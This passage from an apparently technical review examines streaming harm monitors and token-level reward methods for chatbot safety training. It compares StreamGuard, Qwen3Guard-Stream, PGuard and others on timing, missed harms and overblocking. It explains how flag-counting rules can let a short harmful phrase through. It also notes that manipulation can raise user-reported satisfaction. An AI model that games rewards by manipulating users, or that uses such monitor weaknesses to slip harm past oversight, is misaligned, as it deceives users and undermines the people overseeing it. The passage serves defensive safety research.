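Training can also make a model better at predicting outcomes but worse at judging steps. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model, improved quickly on outcomes, but its step score peaked early and then fell. On the records of AI agents, TIPS raised the Thinking model's accuracy at finding the first error only from 43.7% to 49.1%. Fan and colleagues suggest that an agent can fail by leaving something out, in which case no single step is clearly wrong. They didn't test harmful responses. A response that gives one dangerous dose seems similar to a mathematical solution with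 one wrong step, while a leak that takes three innocent-looking steps seems closer to the agent failures.

### StreamGuard: sixteen continuations for each beginning

StreamGuard, the monitor in *Predict, Don't React*, learns future risk from sampled continuations. For a prompt x and the beginning y₁…yₜ of a response, its training target is

v̂ₜ = (1/M) Σ O(x, y₁…yₜ + continuation m),

where the sum runs over M continuations and O is a safety classifier's score for the completed response, between 0 and 1. Two Llama models and two Qwen models each write four continuations, so M is 16, and Qwen3Guard-8B scores the results. The complete response gets its ordinary label as the target. After training, the monitor predicts the risk directly from the text, so it doesn't need to sample anything while a chatbot is writing.

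These targets avoid the main error of copied labels. A harmless opening gets a low target if most of its continuations are harmless, even if the response it came from was harmful. Producing the targets takes a lot of computation, though, because a 400-token response would need 6,400 continuations if every token had its own target. The researchers found that a version with a target at about every eighth token did almost as well as versions with more targets.

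A comparison of StreamGuard with Qwen3Guard-Stream used the 813 harmful responses from Qwen3Guard-Stream's localization test. An alarm counted as on time if it came by the end of the sentence that annotators had marked as the start of the harm.

| Result | StreamGuard | Qwen3Guard-Stream |
|---|---|---|
| On time | 92.6% | 89.9% |
| Late | 2.5% | 2.2% |
| Missed | 4.9% | 7.9% |

StreamGuard's advantage comes entirely from missing fewer responses. Of the responses each monitor flagged at all, StreamGuard flagged 97.4% on time and Qwen3Guard-Stream 97.6%. So the result is good evidence that forecasting helps a monitor detect harm, but not that it improves timing.

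The test also can't detect alarms that come too early. In 91% of the responses, the marked sentence was the first one, so a monitor that stopped every response immediately would have scored 100%. StreamGuard isn't doing that, since it raised about as few false alarms as its competitor on a separate set of harmless responses. But because harm nearly always starts in the first sentence, the test provides little evidence that a monitor can find harm that starts later. The same problem weakens Qwen3Guard-Stream's earlier result on these responses.

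The choice of models that write the continuations made a larger difference than the choice between the two monitors. StreamGuard was on time for 93.8% of responses with continuations from the smaller Llama model alone, and for 85.9% with continuations from the smaller Qwen model alone. Perhaps the Qwen model more often turns a dangerous beginning into a refusal, which would lower the targets. *Predict, Don't React* recommends avoiding models that refuse too much for this reason, and uses a mixture of four models to depend less on any one model. Still, the monitor learns how these four models tend to finish a response, and the chatbot it monitors in practice may behave differently.

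The on-time rate also depended on the rule for combining the sampled scores. Using the highest score as the target raised the rate to 95.1%, and using the lowest reduced it to 82.5%. As in the example with eight continuations, one dangerous continuation is enough to make a beginning look dangerous when the highest score is used, and one safe continuation is enough to make it look safe when the lowest is used.

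### High risk before any harm

*Predict, Don't React* gives the example of a response that begins "To build a bomb, first you must". It contains no instructions yet, but StreamGuard should give it a high score because the likely continuations are harmful. Suppose nine out of ten continuations explain how to build the bomb, and the tenth ends the sentence with "be out of your mind". All ten share the same beginning, so the text after it must be what makes nine of them harmful.

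Stopping there may still be right. If letting a harmful response through is ten times as bad as blocking a harmless one, stopping is better than letting the response finish whenever the risk is above 1/11, or about 9%. But a streaming monitor can also wait and decide later. If it can reliably stop the response as soon as the first instruction appears, it loses nothing by waiting a few more words, and the tenth response can finish. Future risk is most useful when the monitor might react too late, for example because a single short phrase reveals the dangerous information.

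### Where the analogy with mathematics fails

Expanding 2(3x − 7) to 6x − 7 is wrong in any context and under any policy, but whether a sentence is harmful depends on who asks, what surrounds it and which rules apply. Qwen3Guard's safety policy has no category for mistaken medical advice, so its classifier might score all sixteen continuations of the dangerous paracetamol answer as safe. StreamGuard would then learn to predict no risk for the beginning of that answer.

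Drawing more continuations wouldn't solve this. In mathematics, software compares each final answer with a known correct one, so most of the error in the average comes from chance and shrinks as the number of samples grows. For harm, a judge labels each sample, so its errors also affect the average. If it mislabels every answer about overdoses as harmful, the average will stay wrong however many continuations are drawn.

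Mathematical correctness is also simpler to judge from individual steps than safety is. A proof is valid if every step is valid, which is why Lightman and colleagues could score a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step is correct. But a series of steps can be harmful even when each is harmless in itself, like the three that leaked the document. Labeling all the text up to each step handles such cases better than labeling each step in isolation.

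Uesato and colleagues also warn that, outside mathematics, bad behavior may improve the outcome. In mathematics, bad reasoning usually leads to bad answers, so rewarding good answers also encourages good reasoning. But manipulation, their example, can increase the satisfaction that users report. Training a model on those reports would not mark the manipulative sentences as mistakes, and might teach it to produce more of them.

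The analogy is closest when the harm is a factual error, because a rater can check "four tablets every two hours" against a published dose limit much as an annotator checks a line of algebra. It is weakest when the harm depends on the reader or on a contested policy. Lightman and colleagues leave open how far their results extend beyond mathematics.

### SafeBranch: two choices at the same step

Some safety rules are precise enough for software to check, at least in a simulation. In *SafeBranch*, Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2026) used such rules to train an AI agent that does household tasks in a simulator. The agent might break a rule by putting food on a dirty plate or leaving the tap running. Most of its steps don't affect safety, so labeling a whole attempt unsafe would penalize harmless steps too.

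SafeBranch starts with an attempt that broke a rule. If the rule alone doesn't identify the responsible step, GPT-4o, acting as a critic, finds it. GPT-4o also writes short advice for the agent. The simulator returns to the moment before that step, and the agent reads the advice and chooses again. SafeBranch then deletes the advice, which leaves an unsafe choice and a safe one in the same situation. After a language model filters out bad pairs, SafeBranch trains the agent on the rest with the ordinary DPO loss. Because everything before the two choices is identical, the training targets only the responsible step.

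The table shows the share of tasks agents completed safely. The first column covers 32 tasks of the kind used in training. For the second column, Lee and colleagues replaced the object of each task with one the agent had not seen in training.

| Training | Similar tasks | Tasks with new objects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1% | 4.8% |
| DPO on whole attempts | 0% | 7.5% |
| Imitating safe behavior | 21.9% | 43.4% |
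| SafeBranch | 28.1% | 46.9% |

DPO on whole attempts hardly helped, even though its loss has the same form. Its pairs differed at many steps, most of which had nothing to do with safety. This is the most direct evidence in this area that the position of the training signal within a response or an attempt matters. The advantage over imitation is less certain. It was nine safe completions to seven on the 32 similar tasks, and Lee and colleagues used the same tasks to choose which version of each trained agent to report.

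The agent became safer but completed fewer tasks, counting both safe and unsafe completions. Its completion rate fell from 65.6% to 59.4% on similar tasks and from 80.3% to 69.4% on tasks with new objects. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the critic can misidentify the step at fault, and that their method needs explicit safety rules and a simulator that can restore an earlier state exactly.

A developer can easily restore a chatbot to an earlier state by cutting a response at any token and having the chatbot continue from there. For the paracetamol answer, this would yield two responses that are identical up to "The right dose for an adult is", after which one gives the dangerous dose and the other a safe one. Supplying the rule is harder, because a simulator can check whether the tap is still running, but a developer needs a trustworthy judge to decide which sentence made a response harmful.

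## Dividing one reward among the tokens of a response

A streaming monitor has to find text that a reader should not see, while a training algorithm has to find the choices that the chatbot should make less often, which is the problem of credit assignment. In the paracetamol answer, the monitor can wait for the onset at "hours", but training should mainly make "four" less likely, because that is where the chatbot made its mistake. Some choices matter a great deal for training even though they are harmless to read. For example, "Sure!" at the start of an answer about building a bomb contains no dangerous information, but instructions usually follow it.

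Ordinary RLHF doesn't single out such choices. *RED* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a chatbot asked whether Walt Disney originally created Mickey Mouse. The first word of its answer, "Yes", largely determines the answer's quality, but the whole reward goes to the token that marks the end of the response.

Lafuente-Mercado (2026), in *ARCA*, writes the training update for one response as

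A · Σ wₜ ∇ log π(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁), with Σ wₜ = 1.

The advantage A is the response's reward minus a baseline, such as the average reward of other responses to the same question. The term after wₜ is the adjustment to the chatbot's internal numbers that makes token yₜ more likely. If A is negative, the update makes the token less likely. Weights of 1/T divide A equally among the tokens. A credit assignment method chooses other weights or gives each token its own reward.

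### Rewarding the change in the score

RED scores the response after every token and rewards each token for the change:

rₜ = R(x, y₁…yₜ) − R(x, y₁…yₜ₋₁),

where R is the reward model's score. When we add up these rewards, every intermediate score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel:

Σ rₜ = R(x, y) − R(x).

The new rewards add up to the score of the complete response minus R(x), the score of the question alone. All responses to a question share the same R(x), so subtracting it doesn't change which response is best. So a chatbot that earns the highest possible total under the new rewards also does so under the original ones.

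The same formula works for sentences. Suppose the reward is the negative of a harm score, and the paracetamol answer has a seventh sentence: "Correction: take one or two tablets, at least four hours apart, and no more than eight in a day." The harm scores below are invented. The question alone scores 0.05.

| Sentence | Harm score after it | Its reward | Its reward plus all later ones |
|---|---|---|---|
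| 1. Pain and fever | 0.05 | 0 | −0.20 |
| 2. Tablet strength | 0.05 | 0 | −0.20 |
| 3. Cold remedies | 0.04 | +0.01 | −0.20 |
| 4. Dose | 0.90 | −0.86 | −0.21 |
| 5. See a doctor | 0.88 | +0.02 | +0.65 |
| 6. Children | 0.88 | 0 | +0.63 |
| 7. Correction | 0.25 | +0.63 | +0.63 |

The seven rewards add up to −0.20, the negative of the rise from 0.05 to 0.25. The wrong dose gets a large penalty, and the correction gets a large reward. The chatbot still can't gain by making a mistake in order to correct it, because the two sentences together lower its total reward by 0.23, while a correct dose would hardly have lowered it.

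The last column matters because reinforcement learning usually credits a choice with all the rewards that come after it, since an early choice can affect everything that follows. The harmless first sentence therefore gets −0.20, almost the same as the dose, and "See a doctor" gets +0.65, mostly for a later correction that it didn't cause. Each number in this column equals R(x, y) − R(x, y₁…yₜ₋₁). The subtracted score doesn't depend on the choice made at step t, so it acts as a baseline. Lafuente-Mercado notes that subtracting such a baseline reduces noise without changing the average update. In this idealized case, then, RED's rewards can make learning faster, but they train the chatbot toward the same goal as one reward at the end.

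The position of the reward matters more in real algorithms than in the ideal case. PPO, the algorithm most often used in RLHF, gives later rewards less weight when it credits a token, commonly multiplying the weight by 0.95 for each token of distance. PPO also uses a second model to forecast rewards, which this example leaves out for simplicity. If each word of the original six-sentence answer is one token and the whole penalty comes at the end, the last word, "children", gets 100% of it and "four" gets 29%. If the penalty comes at "hours" instead, "four" gets 81%, the first word of the answer gets 10%, and the sentences after the dose get nothing.

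Differences also avoid the counting errors of deletion, which assigns no blame to a repeated dose and three times too much to the document leak. Differences give the right total in both cases, but the split depends on the order. All the blame for the dose goes to its first statement, and all the blame for the leak goes to the step that creates the public link, even if the earlier steps were just as necessary.

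### Scoring text that isn't finished

RED needs no new training and little extra computation, because the reward model already processes every token to compute the final score. But the reward model was trained on complete responses, and RED also uses it to score partial ones. Suppose the fourth sentence of an answer about paracetamol gives a dangerously wrong dose. The first three sentences contain no dose, so the model may give them a low score for being incomplete. If the fourth sentence adds 0.5 to the score for completeness and loses 0.4 for the error, it still gets a positive reward of 0.1.

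The differences would be easier to interpret if R accurately predicted the completed response's reward, because each token would then get the change in expected reward. Sampling continuations, as StreamGuard does, could provide such predictions but would take much more computation.

*RED* reports that its method outperformed training with one final reward on question answering, summarization, and a task that combines reducing harm with improving helpfulness. The tests used three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the reward model and GPT-4 evaluated their complete responses. The results are evidence that the method trains better chatbots, but the tests didn't check whether the largest penalties fell on the harmful words.

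### Credit from attention

An earlier method divides the final reward without scoring any unfinished text. Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use the attention weights in the reward model's last layer, which determine how much each token feeds into the final score. Their method, attention-based credit (ABC), gives token t the reward

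αₜ · R(x, y),

where the weights αₜ are positive and add up to 1. Developers can mix this with the ordinary reward at the end. The reward model computes the attention weights anyway, so the division itself is almost free.

Because the weights are positive, every token's reward has the same sign as the reward for the whole response. If the corrected paracetamol answer has a negative reward overall, the correction gets a penalty along with the dose, and perhaps a larger one if the reward model relied on it heavily. Attention can at best show which words influenced the score, not whether they raised or lowered it.

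Chan and colleagues prove that a chatbot that is optimal under the new rewards is also optimal under the old ones, again because the rewards of each response add up to the original total or a fixed multiple of it. But this guarantees little about how training reaches that optimum. Suppose 90% of the attention falls on the first three sentences, before the dose. An algorithm that credits each choice only with the rewards after it would give the dose at most a tenth of the penalty, although the dose caused all of it.

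On three tasks, including dialogue, ABC made training faster and more stable. But it did worse than ordinary PPO in *RED*'s question-answering tests. *RED* attributes this to attention weights that don't match what affects the reward model's score.

### Replacing one token at a time

P2T, a newer method, tries to measure that response directly. Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, define a token's influence as the change in the reward when an empty token takes its place:

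Iᵢ = R(E) − R(E with eᵢ replaced by e₀).

E is the list of vectors that represent the tokens inside the reward model, eᵢ is the vector for token i, and e₀ is the vector for a padding token that almost never occurs within a response. This is an estimate of contribution for single tokens. Calculating it exactly would take a separate run of the reward model for every token, so P2T approximates it from the slope of the reward:

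Iᵢ ≈ ∇R(eᵢ) · (eᵢ − e₀).

One forward and one backward pass give the slopes for all tokens. The approximation is exact only if the reward changes at a constant rate between the two vectors. Replacing a whole word is a large change, so the estimate can be quite inaccurate.

P2T starts with a process reward model, which has already scored each step of a solution. A token in a step with reward Rₛ gets

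Rₛ + 0.5 · wᵢ · Rₛ, with wᵢ = |Iᵢ| / Σ|Iⱼ|.

Suppose the sentence with the dangerous dose is one step with a reward of −0.8, and "four" accounts for half of the total influence. The reward for "four" is then −0.8 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = −1.0. A word with no influence gets −0.8, so most of the penalty still falls equally on every word in the sentence. The formula also ignores the sign of the influence, so a word that made the sentence less harmful gets the same extra penalty as one that made it more harmful by the same amount. P2T's developers tried a version that uses the sign, but it did worse.

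Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 48.0% on seven mathematics tests after training with rewards for final answers only. Adding step rewards from a second reward model raised the average to 50.6%, and dividing those rewards among tokens with P2T raised it to 53.8%. More than half of the total gain therefore came from dividing the rewards within steps.

The gain depended on the choice of empty token. Accuracy fell to 50.3%, slightly below the result with no division, when the marker that ends a response replaced padding. The choice of process reward model mattered about as much, since the weakest of three gave 50.0%. P2T also helped with code and with questions about images, but it was not tested on harmful text. To use P2T for harm, a developer would first need a model that can judge individual sentences, and building that model is most of the localization problem.

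Lafuente-Mercado describes another way token weights can fail. Many developers save memory by training only a small add-on to a frozen language model. The trained model and the frozen one then give most tokens similar probabilities. Weights based on the differences can become almost equal, or tiny differences can concentrate nearly all the weight on a few irrelevant tokens. Developers can check for both problems by computing the effective number of tokens, 1/Σwₜ², which is 65 if 65 tokens have equal weights and 1 if one token has all the weight. If this number is at either extreme, a disappointing result may be due to bad weights rather than a flaw in credit assignment itself. The same problem could affect implicit process rewards, which use such differences. The argument is mainly theoretical, with experiments on mathematics problems and one small model.

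### Are tokens too small?

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S2T-RLHF*, question the assumption that finer division is better. They argue that dividing a reward very finely can turn the reward model's random errors into strong training signals for particular tokens. People judge responses by their claims and tone, and one noisy number for a whole response contains little information about individual words.

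The S2T-RLHF method first divides the reward among sentences. It replaces each sentence with several alternatives and records how much the reward changes. A formula from bargaining theory then turns these changes into a positive share for each sentence. Within a sentence, a small network assigns each token a share, and limits on these shares keep any one token from dominating.

The sentence stage spreads the reward beyond the most important sentence so that other useful sentences also get credit. This makes sense for a good explanation, where several sentences contribute. It suits harm less well because every sentence gets a positive share, even if the shares are unequal, so a negative reward penalizes "See a doctor" as well as the dose.

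Testing the alternative sentences is slow. On the same hardware, one training step took 11.7 seconds with ordinary RLHF, 13.2 with ABC and 21.2 with S2T-RLHF. It took 27.0 seconds with SCAR, a method based on Shapley values, which average a part's effect over the different orders in which the parts could be added. SCAR is slower, but Shapley values divide the blame more fairly than differences do. They give each of the three necessary steps in the document leak a third of the blame, and each statement of the repeated dose half.

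To test their claim about noise, Chen and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B, a Google model. In one run with a high learning rate, rewards under ABC and SCAR fell below zero and stayed there for much of training, while S2T-RLHF remained stable. The evidence from ordinary runs is weaker. During the first 1,000 steps, the training objective changed by an average of 0.001 between measurements with S2T-RLHF and 0.011 with ordinary RLHF, but the reported spreads of 0.013 and 0.034 are larger than that difference. Dividing the reward only within sentences led to a higher final reward than dividing it only between them, but the model drifted further from its starting point, so token-level credit seems useful but riskier.

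Chen and colleagues also tested safety. They trained models on general preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, then compared the models' responses to four sets of prompts not used in training. The table shows how often a reward model rated S2T-RLHF's response higher and how often it rated the other method's higher.

| Prompts | Against ordinary RLHF | Against ABC | Against SCAR |
|---|---|---|---|
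| RealToxicityPrompts | 48.4% to 45.4% | 46.9% to 48.9% | 51.6% to 44.4% |
| AdvBench | 52.5% to 43.4% | 52.5% to 41.4% | 44.4% to 49.6% |
| ToxiGen | 46.6% to 43.4% | 42.4% to 46.4% | 47.7% to 47.5% |
| SafeRLHF | 53.5% to 45.3% | 48.7% to 48.1% | 50.1% to 45.9% |

S2T-RLHF narrowly beat ordinary RLHF on all four sets. It won five comparisons and lost three against the two token-level methods, so the table doesn't show that sentences are a better unit than tokens for safety. The judge was a larger model from the same family as the reward model used in training. It scores overall preference, so a response could win for being better written rather than less harmful.

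### Detoxification with a reward for each sentence

*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) tested the difference formula on toxic language by training GPT-2 large to continue prompts that often lead to toxic text. One version of the model got a single reward for each complete continuation, equal to 1 minus its toxicity score from Perspective API. The other got a reward after every sentence, equal to the toxicity score before the sentence minus the score after it. By the telescoping argument, the two kinds of reward have the same total apart from a constant.

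The researchers sampled four continuations per prompt and averaged the highest toxicity score from each prompt. Lower perplexity indicates more fluent text.

| Training | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.192 | 9.58 |
| One reward per continuation | 0.130 | 11.75 |
| One reward per sentence | 0.081 | 9.77 |

Averaged over three training runs, sentence rewards lowered toxicity by 58%, compared with 32% for the single reward, and left fluency almost unchanged. Toxicity also fell much faster during training, as expected if sentence rewards made the same goal easier to learn. Sentence rewards required more calls to Perspective API, one for each sentence.

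This is strong evidence that the position of the reward can matter even when the total stays the same, but it comes from an easy case. The continuations had at most 48 tokens, so there were only a few sentences to choose from, and insults are often recognizable from a single word. Perspective API also provided both the training rewards and the final scores, so any toxic wording it failed to detect would not have been penalized in training or counted in the results.

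For factual errors, Wu, Hu and colleagues asked people to mark the faulty parts of answers instead of deriving credit from a score. Annotators often disagreed about where an error began and ended, but agreed reasonably well on whether a sentence contained a false claim. Marking the errors in one answer took about six minutes, the same as comparing four answers to a question in pairs. For short answers like these, which were several dozen words long, collecting direct labels may therefore take little more time than collecting preferences. Models trained on the marked errors made fewer mistakes of every type than models trained on the preferences.

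### Token-weighted DPO

Li and colleagues, who built FineHarm, used their Streaming Content Monitor to weight the tokens in DPO. If y⁺ is the chosen response, y⁻ the rejected one, and sₜ the monitor's harm score for token t of the rejected response, the loss is

−log σ( β log [π(y⁺) / π_ref(y⁺)] − β Σ sₜ log [π(y⁻ₜ) / π_ref(y⁻ₜ)] ),

where each probability depends on the question and the preceding text. If every sₜ is 1, this is ordinary DPO.

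An opening that both responses share cancels out in ordinary DPO, but not here, because the weights apply only to the rejected response. Each shared token keeps a weight of 1 − sₜ, and training makes it more likely. This does no damage when the shared text is a harmless sentence about fever, but if both responses begin with "Sure!" and the monitor gives that word a low score, training will reinforce it.

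Li and colleagues applied both methods to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model whose safety training had been removed. GPT-4.1 then rated the responses to harmful prompts on a scale from 1 to 10, with higher scores for less harmful responses.

| Category | Before training | DPO | Token-weighted DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social bias | 5.29 | 5.57 | 5.64 |
| Pornographic | 3.33 | 4.11 | 5.11 |
| Crime | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
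| Privacy | 1.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Emotional harm | 2.30 | 2.60 | 7.20 |
| Physical harm | 3.90 | 5.70 | 3.90 |
| Insult | 7.50 | 6.50 | 7.60 |
| Immoral | 1.10 | 1.30 | 1.90 |

Token-weighted DPO scored higher than DPO in six categories, tied in one, and scored lower in physical harm, where it did no better than the untrained model. Its simple average over the categories is 4.19, compared with 3.47 for DPO. Emotional harm accounts for 80% of that difference, and without it the averages are 3.76 and 3.60.

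The samples also seem to have been very small. In six of the eight categories, every average has a zero in its second decimal place, as it would with ten responses per category. With only ten responses, the jump in the emotional harm average could come from five responses changing from the worst possible score to the best.

On MT-Bench, which tests helpfulness in ordinary two-turn conversations, GPT-4.1 scored the untrained model 6.86, DPO 5.61 and token-weighted DPO 5.42. Li and colleagues call the last two scores comparable, which is fair for a gap of 0.19. But if sparing harmless words protects helpfulness, token-weighted DPO should have lowered the score less than ordinary DPO did, and it instead lowered it slightly more. MT-Bench doesn't separately measure how often a model refuses harmless requests.

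Li and colleagues describe their experiment as preliminary. It used one model and one automatic judge, so it can show that the method is workable and perhaps worth a larger test, but not whether small differences would remain with another training run, another judge or a different starting model. The model also had no safety training, which left it an unusual amount of harmful behavior to unlearn. A chatbot that already refuses most harmful requests might respond differently to the method.

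The comparison also changed β, which Li and colleagues set to 0.1 for DPO and 0.05 for the token-weighted version. A lower β lets a model move further from its starting point. Harm scores below 1 also weaken the total push against rejected responses, regardless of which tokens receive them. A useful control would use the same β and shuffle each response's harm scores among its tokens. If the shuffled scores worked just as well, the improvement could not have come from locating the harmful words.

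## Whether localization makes monitors block fewer harmless responses

Other things being equal, localization should reduce overblocking, because a monitor that can recognize a dangerous dose doesn't need to give the word "paracetamol" a high score. Suppose a monitor trained on copied labels scores the drug's name at 0.8 and a dangerous dose at 0.9. The developer needs a threshold between the two, and a threshold of 0.85 will block some harmless answers whose scores are slightly higher than usual. If a monitor trained to find the harm scores the name at 0.05 and the dose at 0.9, a threshold of 0.5 is far from both scores, so a slightly higher score for the name would not block a harmless answer.

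A streaming monitor has more chances to wrongly stop a response than a classifier for complete responses, because it makes a decision at every token instead of once per response. It also can't undo a stop. In the system that Sharma and colleagues built at Anthropic, a single token with a score above the threshold ended the response.

### The arithmetic of repeated checks

If a monitor wrongly flags each harmless token with probability p, and its errors are independent, it stops a harmless response of T tokens with probability

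1 − (1 − p)^T.

Even a monitor that wrongly flags only 1 in 100,000 tokens would stop about 2% of harmless responses that are 2,000 tokens long, and 18% of those that are 20,000 tokens long. To stop only one in a thousand harmless responses of 2,000 tokens, the monitor could make no more than one error per 2 million tokens.

Real errors are correlated. Neighboring tokens share nearly all their context, so a monitor that gets one wrong will often get the next wrong too. If false flags always came in runs of ten, the same error rate would produce a tenth as many separate mistakes, and the 2% would fall to 0.2%. Errors also cluster by subject. A monitor that tends to flag text about medicines may make dozens of mistakes in one answer about paracetamol and none in a hundred answers about cooking. The formula therefore predicts poorly how often a real monitor will block harmless responses, but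 it shows why a monitor with high accuracy on tokens can still block many of them.

Checking less often leaves fewer chances for error. *PGuard* (2026), from a team at Alibaba, describes a probe that scored only every tenth token in its main classification tests. A response of 2,000 tokens would then get 200 checks, and if errors are independent, the 2% again falls to 0.2%. However, checking every tenth token can delay the detection of harm by up to nine tokens.

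This arithmetic applies to every streaming monitor, regardless of how its training data was labeled. Better localization can lower p, but the monitor must still make thousands of correct judgments in a row to let a long harmless response through.

### Requiring more than one flag

Developers can also require more evidence before the monitor stops a response. Anthropic's probe averages its scores over neighboring tokens, so one stray high score has little effect. StreamGuard, the forecasting monitor in *Predict, Don't React*, uses a rule from Qwen3Guard-Stream that counts a response as unsafe only after two consecutive unsafe predictions. If the monitor wrongly flags 1 in 100,000 tokens and these errors are independent, the chance of two in a row somewhere in 2,000 tokens is about 0.00002%. But if half of all false flags are followed by another, the rule prevents only half of the false stops.

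The Streaming Content Monitor, which Li and colleagues trained on FineHarm's word labels, stops a response once it has flagged k tokens anywhere in the response. This tolerates a few scattered mistakes, but the count never goes down, so longer harmless responses are more likely to be stopped by mistake. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags one token in 1,000, its errors are independent, and it stops a response at four flags. It would stop about 0.2% of harmless 500-token responses and 73% of harmless 5,000-token responses. If it instead required two consecutive flags, it would stop only about 0.5% of the longer ones.

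All these rules can miss harm that takes only a few words, and counting flags can penalize a monitor for locating that harm precisely. If k is ten, a monitor that flags only the five words "four tablets every two hours" will never stop the paracetamol answer. A less precise monitor that keeps flagging the harmless text after "hours" would reach ten flags and stop the answer, but only after the user had read the dose.

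Waiting for a longer run of high risk scores makes sense only if false alarms tend to be shorter than real ones. *PGuard* reports how long the runs last but doesn't separate false alarms from real ones. Among the samples that its moving-average version flagged on one safety benchmark, about 93% had at least 50 consecutive tokens with a risk score above 0.5, compared with 60–69% for a version without memory of earlier tokens. Requiring a long run would therefore lose few of the moving-average version's alarms. But a moving average also carries a mistaken high score forward to later tokens, so its false alarms may last as long as its real ones.

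Li and colleagues found that as k grew, the precision of their monitor (the share of stopped responses that were harmful) rose from about 84% to 98%, while its recall (the share of harmful responses that it stopped) fell from about 99% to 91%. With FineHarm's mix of harmful and harmless responses, this means the share of harmless responses stopped fell from roughly 15% to 1.5%.

### Harmless responses on FineHarm

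The largest reported gain from a monitor with token labels comes from the same paper. Li and colleagues trained ordinary classifiers on complete responses, then ran them either once on each complete response or after every token on the unfinished text, as a streaming service would. The table shows the share of harmless responses that each method let through.

| Parameters | Ordinary classifier, complete response | Ordinary classifier, unfinished text | Streaming Content Monitor |
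|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 96.8% | 87.6% | 96.1% |
| 1.5 billion | 98.2% | 79.2% | 97.9% |
| 7 billion | 93.3% | 63.2% | 97.7% |

At 7 billion parameters, the ordinary classifier wrongly stopped more than a third of the harmless responses when it read unfinished text, compared with 2.3% for the Streaming Content Monitor, even though Li and colleagues gave the classifier a stricter rule for stopping a response. The classifier had to score ten tokens at 0.9 or higher, while their own monitor had to score only four above 0.7.

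However, the ordinary classifier was trained only on complete responses, so its errors on unfinished ones may have had little to do with where harm was located. Training it on unfinished responses with copied labels might have solved much of the problem, but the paper doesn't include that comparison. Compared with a classifier that reads the complete response, the Streaming Content Monitor blocked slightly more harmless responses at the two smaller sizes and fewer at the largest. The advantage at the largest size is hard to interpret because the 7-billion-parameter classifier did worse on complete responses than the 1.5-billion-parameter one, which suggests that its training went poorly.

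The harmless responses were also easier to judge than those in real use, because many harmless answers that look harmful were removed when FineHarm was built. *PGuard* reports that the same monitor blocked a much larger share of responses on other data, with an average of 6.2% across two sets of harmless questions that sound risky and 9.1% on WildChat.

### Harmless answers that sound dangerous

StreamGuard's developers tested for overblocking with harmless responses from XSTest that share much of their vocabulary with dangerous requests. A monitor that reacts to topics should do badly on these responses. The developers compared StreamGuard, which learns to predict future risk from each beginning of a response, with Qwen3Guard-Stream, which learns where the harm starts. The table shows the share of harmless responses that each monitor flagged.

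| Sizes compared | StreamGuard | Qwen3Guard-Stream |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion and 8 billion | 4.5% | 4.6% |
| 3 billion and 4 billion | 6.0% | 4.9% |
| 1 billion and 0.6 billion | 6.3% | 7.1% |
| 0.6 billion and 0.6 billion | 7.2% | 7.1% |

Neither monitor consistently blocks fewer harmless responses. The first three versions of StreamGuard use Llama models. The last uses a Qwen3 model, as its competitor does, and the results for those two are practically the same. Minor changes in training affected the rate of blocking harmless responses more than the choice between forecasting and finding the onset did. When the researchers varied only how many tokens had training targets, this rate ranged from 4.1% to 5.7% for the largest StreamGuard.

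Earlier alarms came with more false positives. Training on the most harmful of the sampled continuations, which had given the best on-time rate, raised the false positive rate from 4.5% to 6.8%. Training on the least harmful one lowered it to 4.1%, but the monitor stopped far fewer harmful responses on time.

*PGuard* compares a wider range of monitors. The table shows the share of harmless responses each monitor flagged on risky-sounding questions (XSTest and OR-Bench) and on more ordinary material (WildChat and Alpaca, a public set of instructions with answers). The last column shows the average F1 on eight tests of harmful and harmless responses.

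| Monitor | Judges | Risky-sounding | Ordinary | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | complete response | 0.31% | 0.89% | 81.6% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | complete response | 1.63% | 2.20% | 86.6% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | unfinished text | 0.45% | 1.03% | 83.0% |
| Streaming Content Monitor | unfinished text | 6.24% | 5.27% | 78.2% |
| PGuard, moving average | unfinished text | 4.48% | 2.32% | 85.8% |
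| NExT-Guard | unfinished text | 44.13% | 4.27% | 63.4% |

WildGuard, which doesn't locate harm within a response, blocked the fewest harmless responses. NExT-Guard blocked by far the most in the risky-sounding sets, although its stops had matched the human-marked onsets best in its developers' timing study. This contrast isn't strong evidence against the hypothesis, because the two tests used different versions of NExT-Guard. Alibaba's team ran it on the activations of a general-purpose model instead of a safety classifier, and chose its thresholds themselves because no official settings were available.

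The two Qwen3Guard monitors are more closely matched, since they share a developer and an underlying model. The streaming version, which uses labels for where the harm begins, flagged fewer harmless responses than the version that reads complete responses. In *FreoStream*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026) found the opposite with smaller versions of the same two monitors. On responses written by GPT-4o, the over-refusal rate was 28.4% for the streaming monitor and 17.1% for the whole-response monitor.

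Differences in how readily the monitors flag a response could explain both of these seemingly conflicting results, even if the monitors are equally able to find harm. In Alibaba's tests, the streaming monitor blocked fewer harmless responses than the whole-response monitor but had a lower F1. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, the streaming monitor blocked more harmless responses but let 17.2% of attacks succeed, compared with 30.3% for the whole-response monitor. In both cases, the monitor that blocked fewer harmless responses did worse on the other measure.

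PGuard learns from labels on segments of a response but has no version trained on whole-response labels, so it doesn't directly test localization. It does compare versions with and without a moving average that carries information from earlier tokens, using the same labels and underlying model. On Qwen3-8B, adding the moving average reduced false alarms on risky-sounding questions from 7.1% to 4.5% and raised F1 from 81.5% to 85.8%. Since both measures improved, a more cautious threshold can't be the whole explanation. Using more of the context seems to help, at least for this probe.

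### Anthropic's refusal rates

The refusal rates Anthropic has published from its real traffic fell sharply between 2025 and 2026. The drop isn't clear evidence for the new probe, whose training concentrates on the most suspicious tokens, because Cunningham and colleagues also report rates for the systems in between, none of which used the probe.

| System | Refused in real traffic |
|---|---|
| Original system, 2025 | 0.38% |
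| Same design, rebuilt | 0.073% |
| One classifier for prompt and response together | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 0.036% |
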